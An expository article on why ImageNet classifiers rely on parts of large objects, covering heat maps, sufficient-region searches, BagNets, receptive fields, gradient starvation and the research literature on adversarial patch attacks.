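# Why image classifiers rely on part of a large object, and whether this makes them vulnerable to patch attacks

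## Classifiers, heat maps and patch attacks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, 398 of them animals. The classifier is nearly always a neural network trained on over a million of those photographs. Such a network often doesn't need to see a whole object to label it. For example, it can identify a cow mostly from its head. *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* (2023) includes a heat map, which scores each image region by its estimated contribution to a label, that highlights a cow's head but not its body or legs. Older heat maps for a hen and a briard, a large herding dog, show much the same pattern.

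A small square with the right pattern, pasted into a picture or printed and placed in the scene, can also make these networks give the wrong label. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) took a photograph that a network had correctly labelled "French Bulldog" and replaced a square covering about 8% of the picture with such a pattern. They put the square in the top left corner to keep it off the main object. The network then labelled the picture "Soccer Ball".

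Relying on part of an object may make a classifier more vulnerable to patch attacks. If the label "cow" depends on the head alone, the rest of the animal adds no evidence for that label, so a small patch has little to outweigh. But this argument conflates several concepts that need separate names, and it depends on how the network computes its scores.

### From image to score

A convolutional network passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before. The last of these layers produces a coarse grid, 7 by 7 cells in the network GoogLeNet and 14 by 14 in some others. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, called features, and each feature measures how strongly some visual pattern (fur, an eye, the rim of a wheel) is present around that place. The network then averages each feature over the whole grid, though some designs take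 the maximum instead. For each class it multiplies the averages by learned weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In symbols, with $A^k_{ij}$ for feature $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, $w^c_k$ for the weights and $b_c$ for the bias, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest score gives the label.

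Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that one can do the two sums in the other order. If one applies the weights in each cell first, the result is a class activation map,

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j),$$

and the score is the average of the map plus the bias. (Their own version sums where this one averages, and sets the bias to zero.) The briard and the hen come from their paper.

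In a made-up example, the grid has four cells and there are two features. Feature 1 responds to muzzles and ears and has the values 4, 0, 0 and 0. Feature 2 responds to short hair and has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. The class "cow" has a weight of 3 for feature 1, a weight of 1 for feature 2 and a bias of 0.5. Each feature averages 1 over the grid, so the score is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. Applying the weights in each cell first gives a map with the values 12, 1, 1 and 2. These average 4, and adding the bias gives the same score of 4.5. The first cell, which contains the head, accounts for 12 of the map's total of 16, or three quarters.

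Many networks have further layers between the grid and the score, so they have no single weight per feature. For these networks, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each feature by the rate at which the class score $y^c$ changes with it, averaged over the $Z$ cells of the grid, $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$. The Grad-CAM map is $\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a network that only averages and weights the features, this map equals the class activation map up to a constant factor, except that negative cells become zero.

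### Three meanings of "attention"

Researchers use a network's "attention" to mean three different things: a heat map of this kind, the regions whose removal or isolation changes the label, and a set of numbers inside one family of networks, the transformers.

A heat map is calculated after the network has given its answer, whereas removal is an experiment on the input. For instance, *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) describes blacking out one part of an object and checking whether the network is still confident of the class. Isolation keeps a few cells of the image and hides the rest. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searches for minimal sets of cells that keep the score above a threshold on their own. Such a set is a sufficient region when the threshold is 90% of the network's confidence on the full image.

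The four-cell cow example shows that these measures can give different results. The heat map gives the head three quarters of the credit for "cow". Suppose the runner-up class scores 1, and blacking out the head sets the head cell to zero. The score for "cow" then falls from 4.5 to 1.5, which is still higher than the runner-up's, so the label doesn't change.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square pieces and turns each into a vector called a token. In self-attention, each token takes a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. An extra token, the class token, gathers the information for the label. Its weights can be drawn over the image, and they look very much like a heat map.

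Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that have no effect on a real network's scores. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a convolutional network while holding at zero every weight that connected the lower part of the last grid to the output. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, 24% of its area, therefore could not affect any score. The network still labelled 66.5% of test images correctly, against 71.5% for the same design without the block. They then showed it pictures with one animal above the blocked strip and another of the same class inside it. On average, Grad-CAM placed about 22% of the map's strength (a ratio of Euclidean norms) in the strip. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature a single weight, $\alpha^c_k$, for the whole grid, so a feature that counts at the top of the picture is highlighted at the bottom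 as well. A network that simply averages its grid doesn't have this problem, because its weights are the same everywhere.

A heat map can also miss the cause of a label. Subramanya and colleagues added a term to the patch's training that penalises Grad-CAM values inside the patch. For ordinary patches, 76% of the map for the wrong label lay on the patch. For penalised patches, the figure was 7%, less than a uniform map would put there, yet they still produced the attacker's chosen label in 78% of images. Only the patch's pixels had changed, so the patch must have caused the error. The penalised patches were also hidden in maps made by sliding a small occluding square across the image, so removal tests can miss the cause too when they remove only a small area.

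Whether a heat map reveals a patch depends on the type of map, even when the patch was not designed to hide. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, computed which pixel changes would undo the misclassification, and the most active window overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases. Hayes, in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, used another gradient map, guided backpropagation, and reported dense clusters around the patch. On one network, a defence that finds and blanks these clusters dealt successfully with about 95% of targeted attacks with patches covering 2% of the image, as long as the attacker did not adapt to it.

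Self-attention weights can also be misleading. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers from four training methods and found sharp attention peaks in all but the one called DINO, often on uniform background such as plain wall or sky. The tokens at the peaks had lost much of the information about their own pixels and held information about the whole image. In the model DINOv2, a simple classifier that read a single peak token identified aircraft types with 79% accuracy, against 17% for an ordinary token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) moved the peaks onto an added blank token outside the image, which visibly changed the attention map but left DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy at 86.3%. A peak on the sky is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the sky's pixels to choose its label.

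The "decisive region" of an image is the part that most influences the predicted label. Given these results, the term means little without a stated way to measure that influence.

### What a patch attack may change

In a patch attack, the attacker may set the pixels of one small region to any values and must leave the rest of the image alone. Let $x$ be the image, $m$ a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and $z$ the attacker's own picture. With $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the attacked image is

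$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot z.$$

The attacker can set $z$ to any valid pixel values, and usually chooses the position of the region too. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines $\mathbb{A}(x)$ as the set of all images that an attacker could make in this way, across all allowed positions and all contents.

In a whole-image perturbation, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, written $\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, which people normally don't notice. The bulldog's patch covered only 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, but each could change by any amount, and the patch is easy to see. Defences against small changes may therefore fail against patches, as Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) warned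 when they introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch*.

To find $z$, the attacker starts from arbitrary pixels and adjusts them step by step to raise the score of the wanted class. Brown and colleagues did this over many images at once, with the patch at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that a single printed sticker would work in new scenes. A network classified their photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside the banana.

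A patch can do harm by two routes. Hidden evidence is evidence for the true label that is lost because the patch covers it. Injected evidence is evidence for a wrong label that the patch's own pixels create. In the four-cell example, put a patch on the second cell, where there was only a little hair. The cow loses one point on its map and drops from 4.5 to 4.25. If the patch's pixels give "soccer ball" a value of 24 in that cell and nothing elsewhere, the ball's average is 6 and it wins, with the head in full view. A patch on the head cell would hide far more: the cow falls to 1.5, and any value above 6 is then enough for the ball. (In a real network a cell's features also depend on pixels well outside the cell, so the damage is never this tidy.)

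Experiments show that a patch placed off the object can change the label almost entirely by adding evidence for another class. Karmon and colleagues put patches covering about 2% of the image in the bottom right corner, away from the main object, and tested the same patches on 100 images not used to make them. With pixel values in the valid range, the network lost the original label in 78.9% of attempts and gave the attacker's label in 74.1%. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes the sticker of Brown and colleagues as a high-confidence "deep net toaster" that overrides the other classes in the image. Brown and colleagues also pasted in an ordinary photograph of a toaster as a control. It worked much less well, so the optimised pixels must carry more evidence for "toaster" than the photograph does.

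### Measuring success and safety

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images whose label changes under attack. For $N$ such images, with true labels $y_i$ and labels $\hat{y}(x'_i)$ after the attack, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x'_i) \neq y_i\right].$$

Some researchers count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives a label chosen in advance, which is harder to achieve and gives lower success rates. Placement affects the rates even more. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted a ready-made patch covering 5% of the image onto ImageNet photographs. At random positions, the patch fooled ResNet-50, a common network, on 39% of images. The figure rose to 84% when they counted every image on which at least one position worked. Success rates from different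 papers are hard to compare unless patch size, placement and target all match.

An attack success rate also covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier is proven to give the correct label on every member of $\mathbb{A}(x)$, whatever a patch of a stated size contains and wherever it lies. Such proofs usually need a classifier built for the purpose. One design, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe, cuts the image into pieces, classifies each piece and counts the votes. Suppose four pieces are classified as "panda" and one as "cat". If a patch can touch two of the panda pieces, the worst case is two votes for "panda" and three for "cat", so the image gets no certificate, even if no patch could actually cause this result. For a given classifier and patch size, the accuracy under the worst possible patch therefore lies somewhere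 between the certified accuracy and the accuracy that remains under the best known attack.

### Three candidate causes

There are three competing explanations for the weakness to patches. The first is that the classifier relies on too little of the object, so a patch has only a small amount of evidence to hide or outweigh. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) uses a related idea, training networks towards a more complete "attention area" to defend against adversarial perturbations. The second is that a patch's pixels affect many cells of the grid, and averaging the cells does not limit how much any one of them can add to a score. The third, which applies to transformers, is that self-attention may give most of the weight to a single region and crowd out what the other tokens contain.

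## How much of a large object a classifier needs

If a classifier relies on only a small part of an object, we should be able to hide most of the picture without changing the label. Vivswan Shitole and colleagues tested this in *One Explanation is Not Enough* by running VGG, a convolutional network from 2014, on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For most of these images, about a fifth of the picture was enough for VGG to keep its label. This doesn't show that VGG ignores the rest of the picture, or that it needs only a fifth of the object.

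### The search for sufficient regions

Shitole and colleagues divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and looked for sufficient regions. A region is sufficient if, with all the other cells blacked out, the classifier's probability for the class is at least 90% of its value on the full image. If VGG gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.8 on the full image, for example, it must still give at least 0.72.

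There are more than 8 billion ways to choose 10 cells out of 49, too many to test. The researchers instead used a beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step. With a beam of three, the search starts with the three highest-scoring cells on a heat map as separate candidates. To each candidate it adds, one at a time, the 15 highest-scoring cells that the candidate doesn't yet contain, which produces 45 partial pictures. VGG classifies these, and the search keeps the three with the highest confidence. It repeats this step until the candidates reach the threshold.

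In about 80% of the images, the search found a sufficient region of 10 cells or fewer, roughly 20% of the picture. In the rest, the smallest region it found had from 11 cells to all 49. If anything, these figures overstate how much of the picture VGG needs, because a search that skips most combinations can easily miss a smaller region.

Grad-CAM maps led to a region of 10 cells or fewer in only about half of the images. Shitole and colleagues attribute the difference to the search testing combinations of cells. In one of their examples, VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart" because a fence on the coast looked like one. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" a probability of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%, but the reflection wasn't enough by itself. A heat map gives each cell one score, so it can't show how the effect of one cell depends on another.

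They also tested how well a heat map helps people predict what a classifier will do when part of an object is hidden. Sixty students each saw two versions of ten images, with different parts hidden, and picked the version they thought the classifier would be more confident about. Students who had a Grad-CAM map averaged 5.3 out of 10, close to the 5 expected from guessing. Those who had a diagram showing several sufficient regions, and the effect of removing single cells from them, averaged 8.6.

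The 20% figure is for one network, VGG, with the hidden cells blacked out. When Shitole and colleagues blurred these cells instead, the same number of visible cells was enough for more of the images. They suspect that black cells create false edges, which lower VGG's confidence. The search was slightly worse at finding small regions on ResNet-50, a deeper network.

### Several regions in one picture

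Even when a small region is sufficient, the rest of the object can still be useful. In one goldfinch photograph, Shitole and colleagues found three regions that each gave VGG high confidence on their own. Across the validation set, a beam search of width 15 found one such region in 79% of images and two to four in 18%, when regions could not share any cells. When two regions could share one cell, it found one region in 59% of images and two to five in 31%.

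The same paper reports an average of about two regions per image without overlap and about five when regions can share one cell. These averages don't match the counts of regions per image. With one shared cell allowed, 90% of images have one to five regions. The other 10% would need about 31 regions each for the average to reach the reported 4.51, but a beam of 15 returns at most 15. The paper also gives three as the most common number, although 59% of images have only one. It is safer to conclude that a sizeable minority of images have more than one sufficient region.

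Even these counts are probably too low. The search starts from cells with high heat-map values, so it may miss usable regions elsewhere on the object. Widening the beam from 3 to 15 raised the share of images with two to five separate regions from 13% to 18%. If the search finds only one region on a large animal, that is weak evidence that the classifier can't use the rest of the body.

### Sets of single pixels

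A cell of a 7 by 7 grid can show a recognisable piece of an object, such as an eye or a wheel. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) worked with single pixels instead. Starting from the full image, they repeatedly removed the pixels that seemed to matter least to the network's confidence, replacing them with an average value. They looked for the smallest set of remaining pixels for which the network still gave the label a probability of at least 0.9. This threshold is fixed, whereas Shitole and colleagues required 90% of the original confidence.

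For Inception v3, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet, 9.14% of the pixels were enough on average to classify an image. But most of these pixels were outside the object. For a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across a sample of 1,000 images, they were concentrated along the borders. This is strong evidence that the network can classify an object from very little of the image, but it doesn't support the idea that the network relies on one distinctive part of the object, such as a cow's head.

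The search method may account for some of the concentration at the borders. Carter and colleagues had to use a faster method for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. When they also ran the faster method on CIFAR-10, it produced sets with many pixels near the edges, while the slower method produced sets that were also sufficient but had a different pattern. An image can have many sufficient sets, and the search method affects which one it finds.

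Which pixels are enough for a correct classification depends heavily on the individual network. On CIFAR-10, one network correctly labelled 94.8% of the test images from the 5% of pixels selected for it. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% correctly from the same pixels. Four people shown images reduced to 5% of their pixels labelled 19.2% correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

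Carter and colleagues nevertheless argue that the selected pixels contain real patterns in the data. To test this, they trained new networks on only these pixels. Inception v3, trained on 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture, correctly labelled 71.4% of validation images reduced in the same way, compared with about 77.5% of full images for the ordinary version. However, the network that guided the selection received the whole picture as input, so the positions of the selected pixels may themselves indicate the label. The 71.4% could then overstate how much information is in the pixels' colours.

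### Small pieces, but many of them

One can also build a network that never combines information from distant parts of an object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered ResNet-50 so that each feature in the last grid depends on one small square of the image. They called the result a BagNet. A BagNet calculates the evidence for every class in each square, averages it over all the squares, and ignores where the squares are. This is the same sum as in a class activation map, except that here each cell of the map really does depend only on its own small piece of the picture. (Some defences against patches use such networks, because a small patch then touches few of the pieces.)

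With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a standard 224 by 224 image, the BagNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of images. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. The squares with the most evidence often show a small detail, such as a flamingo's beak or the place where a groom's suit meets his neck. For the tench, a large fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, the best evidence is often fingers against a greenish background.

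These results show that the pieces can be small, but they don't show that a few pieces are enough, because a BagNet averages over the entire picture. Another test by Brendel and Bethge suggests that the number of pieces matters a great deal. They replaced the evidence in every square with a 1 if it was above a threshold and a 0 otherwise, so a square with overwhelming evidence counted no more than one that barely passed. At some thresholds, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. It should have fallen much more if a few very strong squares normally decided the label. Brendel and Bethge conclude that current networks rely on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities".

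That conclusion extends to ordinary networks, so they needed to check whether those networks also add up pieces independently. Let $\ell(x)$ be the score of a class on image $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ hide one piece of the image, with enough space between the pieces. In a BagNet,

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big).$$

In other words, the drop in score from hiding all the pieces at once equals the sum of the drops from hiding them one at a time. For the four-cell cow, hiding the head lowers the score by 3, hiding the second cell lowers it by 0.25, and hiding both lowers it by 3.25. Brendel and Bethge hid about a quarter of each image in a regular pattern and measured how closely the two sides of the equation agreed in ordinary networks. In VGG-16, pieces more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Pieces interacted more strongly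 in deeper and more accurate networks.

VGG-16 also still classified most pictures correctly after they were scrambled in a way that kept local textures but destroyed the overall shape. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder than the originals. So VGG, the network behind the 20% figure, is unusually similar to a BagNet.

Hiding parts of an image gives a rough idea of how much a network depends on them. Brendel and Bethge hid 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, where a BagNet with 33-pixel squares found the most evidence. The average probability of the leading class was then 0.19 in VGG-16, 0.29 in ResNet-50 and 0.39 in ResNet-152. Hiding a fairly small area therefore affects all three networks a lot, but ResNet-152, the deepest, still gives the leading class about twice the probability that VGG-16 does.

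### Heat maps that miss most of the object

Heat maps that cover only an animal's head are a common problem in object localisation, where researchers train a classifier on labels alone and then use its heat maps to find or outline the object. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) describes the maps from earlier methods as incomplete for large objects and as spilling into the background for small ones. We would expect this pattern if classifiers used only part of a large object.

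But a map can cover more of an object without any change to the classifier. Cai and Abhayaratne measured how well maps match an object's true outline by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, and averaging over classes. On the training images of PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, ordinary class activation maps scored 46.5%. Their own method, Region-CAM, which combines information from several layers of the network and then averages the result over groups of pixels with similar features, scored 60.1%. Much of the apparent narrowness must therefore come from how the older maps are computed. The wider maps don't prove that the classifier uses the whole object either, since the averaging can raise a pixel's score simply because it resembles its neighbours.

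*Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) compares two maps of the same bird. The class activation map mainly covered the head. The second map, which shows how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each pixel, covered a further 55% of the bird and some of the background. About 16% of the bird was in neither map. Changing a pixel can affect the score even if that pixel doesn't support the label, so the second map is no better evidence of what the network relies on. But someone who saw only the first map would have concluded that the network relied on the head, which they probably wouldn't have concluded from the second map alone.

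The size of the highlighted region also depends on the cut-off. Maruf and colleagues follow a common practice and count a pixel as part of the region if its value is at least 25% of the map's maximum. The four-cell cow has map values of 12, 1, 1 and 2, so a 25% cut-off is 3 and only the head passes. At 15%, a second cell passes, and at 5% the whole cow does, although the network and its scores haven't changed. On PASCAL VOC, when Maruf and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best outlines, class activation maps recovered 43.7% of the object area that the usual 25% would have excluded.

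Counting body parts instead of pixels has the same problem. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) is a retrospective by the Oregon State University team that wrote *One Explanation is Not Enough*. The team had earlier extracted a small number of high-level features from a bird classifier and made a heat map for each. On average, a feature covered about 7 of the 15 body parts marked in the data. Reviewers thought this was too many and questioned whether classification was local at all. The team replied that 6 of the 15 parts are in the head, where a blurry map easily spreads from one part to the next, so a feature that covers seven parts could cover little more than the head.

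### Being enough is different from being used

Even if a region is enough on its own, the network may not depend on it when the whole object is visible. For example, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell pictures with a closed outline from pictures with a gap in the outline. ResNet-50 got 99.95% right. A BagNet with 33-pixel squares got close to 90%, so small pieces were nearly enough for the task. The BagNet mostly used a shortcut in the training pictures, where a loose end on a short line meant that the outline was open.

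ResNet-50 can't have depended much on the same shortcut, even though the shortcut was almost enough to solve the task. Funke and colleagues tested this with new pictures in which the distracting lines around the outline often had short segments too. The BagNet failed on these, but ResNet-50 still did well. Similarly, VGG can name a goldfinch from ten cells, but this doesn't show that those ten cells determine the label when the other 39 are present.

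Another problem with tests that blank out most of an image is that the network wasn't trained on such pictures. Carter and colleagues kept only a random 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on full images got about 10% right, no better than guessing. Networks of the same three designs got between 50% and 54% right when they had been trained on pictures with random pixels missing. The remaining pixels therefore contained useful information, but the ordinary networks couldn't use it in such unfamiliar pictures.

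In that experiment, blanking made the pixels look less informative than they were. A search for small sufficient regions may instead make pixels look more informative than they are. It tries many combinations and keeps those with the highest confidence, which can favour combinations where the blank area itself pushes the network towards the label. Blurring or averaging the hidden area may reduce the problem, but a heavily blurred picture is also unlike a normal photograph.

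### A fifth of the image is not a fifth of the object

A classifier that relies on ten cells out of 49 uses about 20% of the picture, whatever the size of the object. If a bird fills a quarter of the picture and all ten cells lie on it, they cover about four fifths of the bird. If a cow fills 80% of the picture, the same ten cells cover only about a quarter of the cow.

The evidence that classifiers need only a small part of a large object is indirect. *One Explanation is Not Enough* doesn't break its results down by object size or report how many of the cells lie on the object. Carter and colleagues found that the number of pixels needed differs between classes, but a class such as "goldfinch" includes both close-ups and distant birds. Brendel and Bethge remark that most objects fill much of the image, which would make the cow the more typical case, but this describes the data rather than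 what the classifier uses.

It wouldn't be hard to test directly whether classifiers need a smaller share of larger objects. One could take photographs with outlined objects, find regions in each that are sufficient for classification, and calculate what share of the object they cover. If that share fell steadily as objects got larger, it would support the idea that classifiers need only a fixed amount of detail. If it stayed roughly constant, the claim about large objects would be wrong.

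These results also come from old models. VGG, Inception v3 and the ResNets date from 2014 to 2016, and even *Region-CAM*, from 2025, demonstrates its method on VGG16 and a 38-layer ResNet. Brendel and Bethge's comparison suggests that deeper networks depend less on isolated pieces, and transformers may differ from convolutional networks in how many parts they combine. We can only guess whether the 20% figure applies to a classifier from 2025 or 2026.

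### People recognise small pieces too

People can also name an object from a small part of it. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They began with ten greyscale photographs of different objects. From each piece they made five slightly poorer versions, by cropping it or lowering its resolution, and showed these to new viewers. They stopped when at least half of the viewers recognised a piece but fewer than half recognised each of its five poorer versions. About 14,000 people took part online, and each saw only one piece from any photograph, so nobody could rely on having seen a larger piece earlier.

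At this limit, a tiny change often made a piece unrecognisable. Funke and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of people who recognised a piece fell by 0.71 on average between the smallest recognisable version and the next one down. The fall was only 0.14 for the computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested on the same pieces. They concluded that human vision uses features that the models lacked. They also noted that such small changes matter little when the full object is visible, because it contains more redundant information.

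Funke and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because the pieces came from a search based on human answers. They repeated the search with a BagNet in place of the human viewers. At each step they kept the version the BagNet classified best, and they stopped when the BagNet gave the correct class a probability below 0.5 for every smaller version. On the photographs from the 2016 experiment, the average fall was now 0.99. For a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

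The 0.99 figure isn't directly comparable with the human figure of 0.71, because the first is a fall in a single network's probability and the second is a fall in the share of people who answered correctly. Other networks might also behave differently, since a BagNet is built to use small pieces. Still, the experiment removes the main reason for thinking that only people have such a sharp limit. People and networks differ more clearly in which pieces they can classify. People do badly on the scattered pixels that are enough for a CIFAR-10 network, and the models in the 2016 experiment did worse than people on the pieces that people had selected.

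People can recognise an object from a small part, yet a coloured square in the corner of a picture doesn't make them mistake a bulldog for a soccer ball. This ability therefore can't be enough to make a viewer vulnerable to patches. If partial reliance makes classifiers vulnerable, it must be because they fail to use the rest of the object when it is in view. Sufficient regions don't measure that failure.

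## Why classifiers come to rely on part of a large object

Researchers have attributed partial reliance to the small area that each feature responds to, the training loss, the set of classes, the way the network pools its final feature grid, and networks' general tendency to discard information. Any of these could explain why a network uses only a small part of a cow. It is harder to explain why it uses the head rather than an equally large piece of the flank.

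### The area each feature responds to

Each feature in the last grid of a convolutional network depends only on the pixels in a limited square of the input, called its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that some pixels in this square affect the feature much more than others. They measured how much a feature changes when a single pixel changes slightly, and called the area where this effect is not negligible the effective receptive field.

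A pixel in the middle of the square can affect the feature through many more routes across the layers than a pixel at the edge. For example, if a one-dimensional image passes through four layers that each add two neighbouring values, the final value depends on five pixels, which enter the sum 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 times. The middle pixel therefore has six times the influence of an end pixel. These numbers are binomial coefficients, and their distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as the number of layers grows.

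The same happens with wider filters. If each of $n$ layers adds up $k$ neighbouring values, the routes from each pixel follow the distribution of a sum of $n$ random whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to $k-1$. By the central limit theorem such a sum is roughly Gaussian. Each number has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances add, so the standard deviation of the influence is

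$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}, \qquad \text{while the full receptive field is } n(k-1)+1 \text{ pixels wide.}$$

The standard deviation of the effective receptive field grows with the square root of the network's depth, while the full width of the receptive field grows linearly with depth. With filters 3 pixels wide, a 20-layer network has a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels and a full width of 41 pixels. With 80 layers, these rise to 7.3 and 161. If the effective field extends two standard deviations to each side, it fills 36% of the full width in the shallower network and 18% in the deeper one.

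Real filters don't have equal weights. Luo and colleagues extended the argument to random weights by applying it to the variance of a pixel's effect. For networks with ReLU, they had to assume that whether each ReLU is on or off is independent of the weights. In their simulations, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the theoretical 0.5. The field's size also depends partly on what the network learns. In a network for labelling street scenes, whose full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150 during training.

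*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) measured the effective field in VGG-16. Kim, Koo and colleagues averaged the effects of pixels over various images and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian, which matched very well ($R^2 = 0.99$). Its standard deviation was 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically, in an image 224 pixels wide.

Suppose a cow fills a square 200 pixels wide, about 80% of such an image, and pixels' influence on the feature cell at its centre falls off with a standard deviation of 32 pixels. Half of that influence comes from a circle with a radius of 38 pixels, which covers 11% of the cow's square. A circle with a radius of 64 pixels accounts for 86% of the influence and covers 32% of the square. A pixel 50 pixels from the centre has 30% of the central pixel's influence, and one 95 pixels away has about 1%. Counting through VGG-16's layers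 gives a full receptive field of 196 pixels, so a cell centred on the head can't respond to a tail at the other end. An object 60 pixels wide, by contrast, would fit inside the 64-pixel circle.

It is tempting to conclude that VGG-16 can see only a third of a large cow. But this limit applies to one cell, and the network uses all of them. In a network that averages its last grid, the effect of pixel $p$ on the score of class $c$ is

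$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_p} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{\partial A^k_{ij}}{\partial x_p},$$

which adds up the pixel's effects through every cell. VGG-16's grid has 14 by 14 cells, spaced 16 pixels apart, so about 150 of them are centred on the cow. No pixel of the cow is more than about 11 pixels from the centre of some cell, where a pixel still has 94% of the maximum influence. The flank can therefore affect the score as easily as the head can. VGG-16 in its original form passes the grid through further layers instead of averaging it, but these layers also receive every cell. BagNets, with their tiny squares, are an even clearer case.

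The effective receptive field explains why a network's features tend to describe details, such as a muzzle or a patch of hide, and why no single feature describes the whole of a large cow. But it applies equally to all parts of the cow, so something else must explain why the muzzle affects the classification more than the hide does.

### How the training loss neglects weaker parts

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. In a network that averages its last grid, the gradient for the weight of feature $k$ in the correct class is

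$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w^c_k} = -(1-p)\,\bar{A}_k,$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ is the average of the feature over the grid. The factor $1-p$ is the same for all features. It is 0.5 when the network is 50% confident, 0.01 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. Once the head has made the network confident, the weights for the rest of the body hardly change either.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a network has to separate cows from one other class, and every cow picture contains a head feature that averages 3 and a body feature that averages 1. The probability of "cow" is $1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the cow score minus the other class's score, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes the head weight three times as much as the body weight. A feature's contribution to $u$ is its weight times its value, so the head contributes nine times as much as the body throughout training.

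The network reaches 99% confidence at a gap of 4.6, of which the head supplies 4.14 and the body 0.46. Given a body without a head, it would be only 61% confident. If there had been no head feature in training, the body would have supplied the whole 4.6 and been enough for 99% confidence by itself. More training raises confidence on the body alone, but very slowly. To raise it from 61% to 72%, the network must train until it is 99.99% confident on the full cow, which takes nearly a hundred times as long as reaching 99% when the training steps are small and fixed in size.

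Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied features that differ in frequency. In their model, every image of a class contains one feature and a fraction $\lambda$ of the images also contains a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so the second feature alone is enough to identify the class with certainty. They proved that if training stops when the network's confidence reaches $1-\delta$ on every image of the class, its confidence on an image with only the second feature is at most

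$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

This limit is 72% when the second feature is in 10% of the images and training stops at 99.99% confidence. It rises to 99%, which is hardly a restriction, when the feature is in half of the images. The theorem therefore predicts serious neglect only for parts that are rarely visible. It also depends on strong assumptions, including that different neurons respond to the two classes from the start of training.

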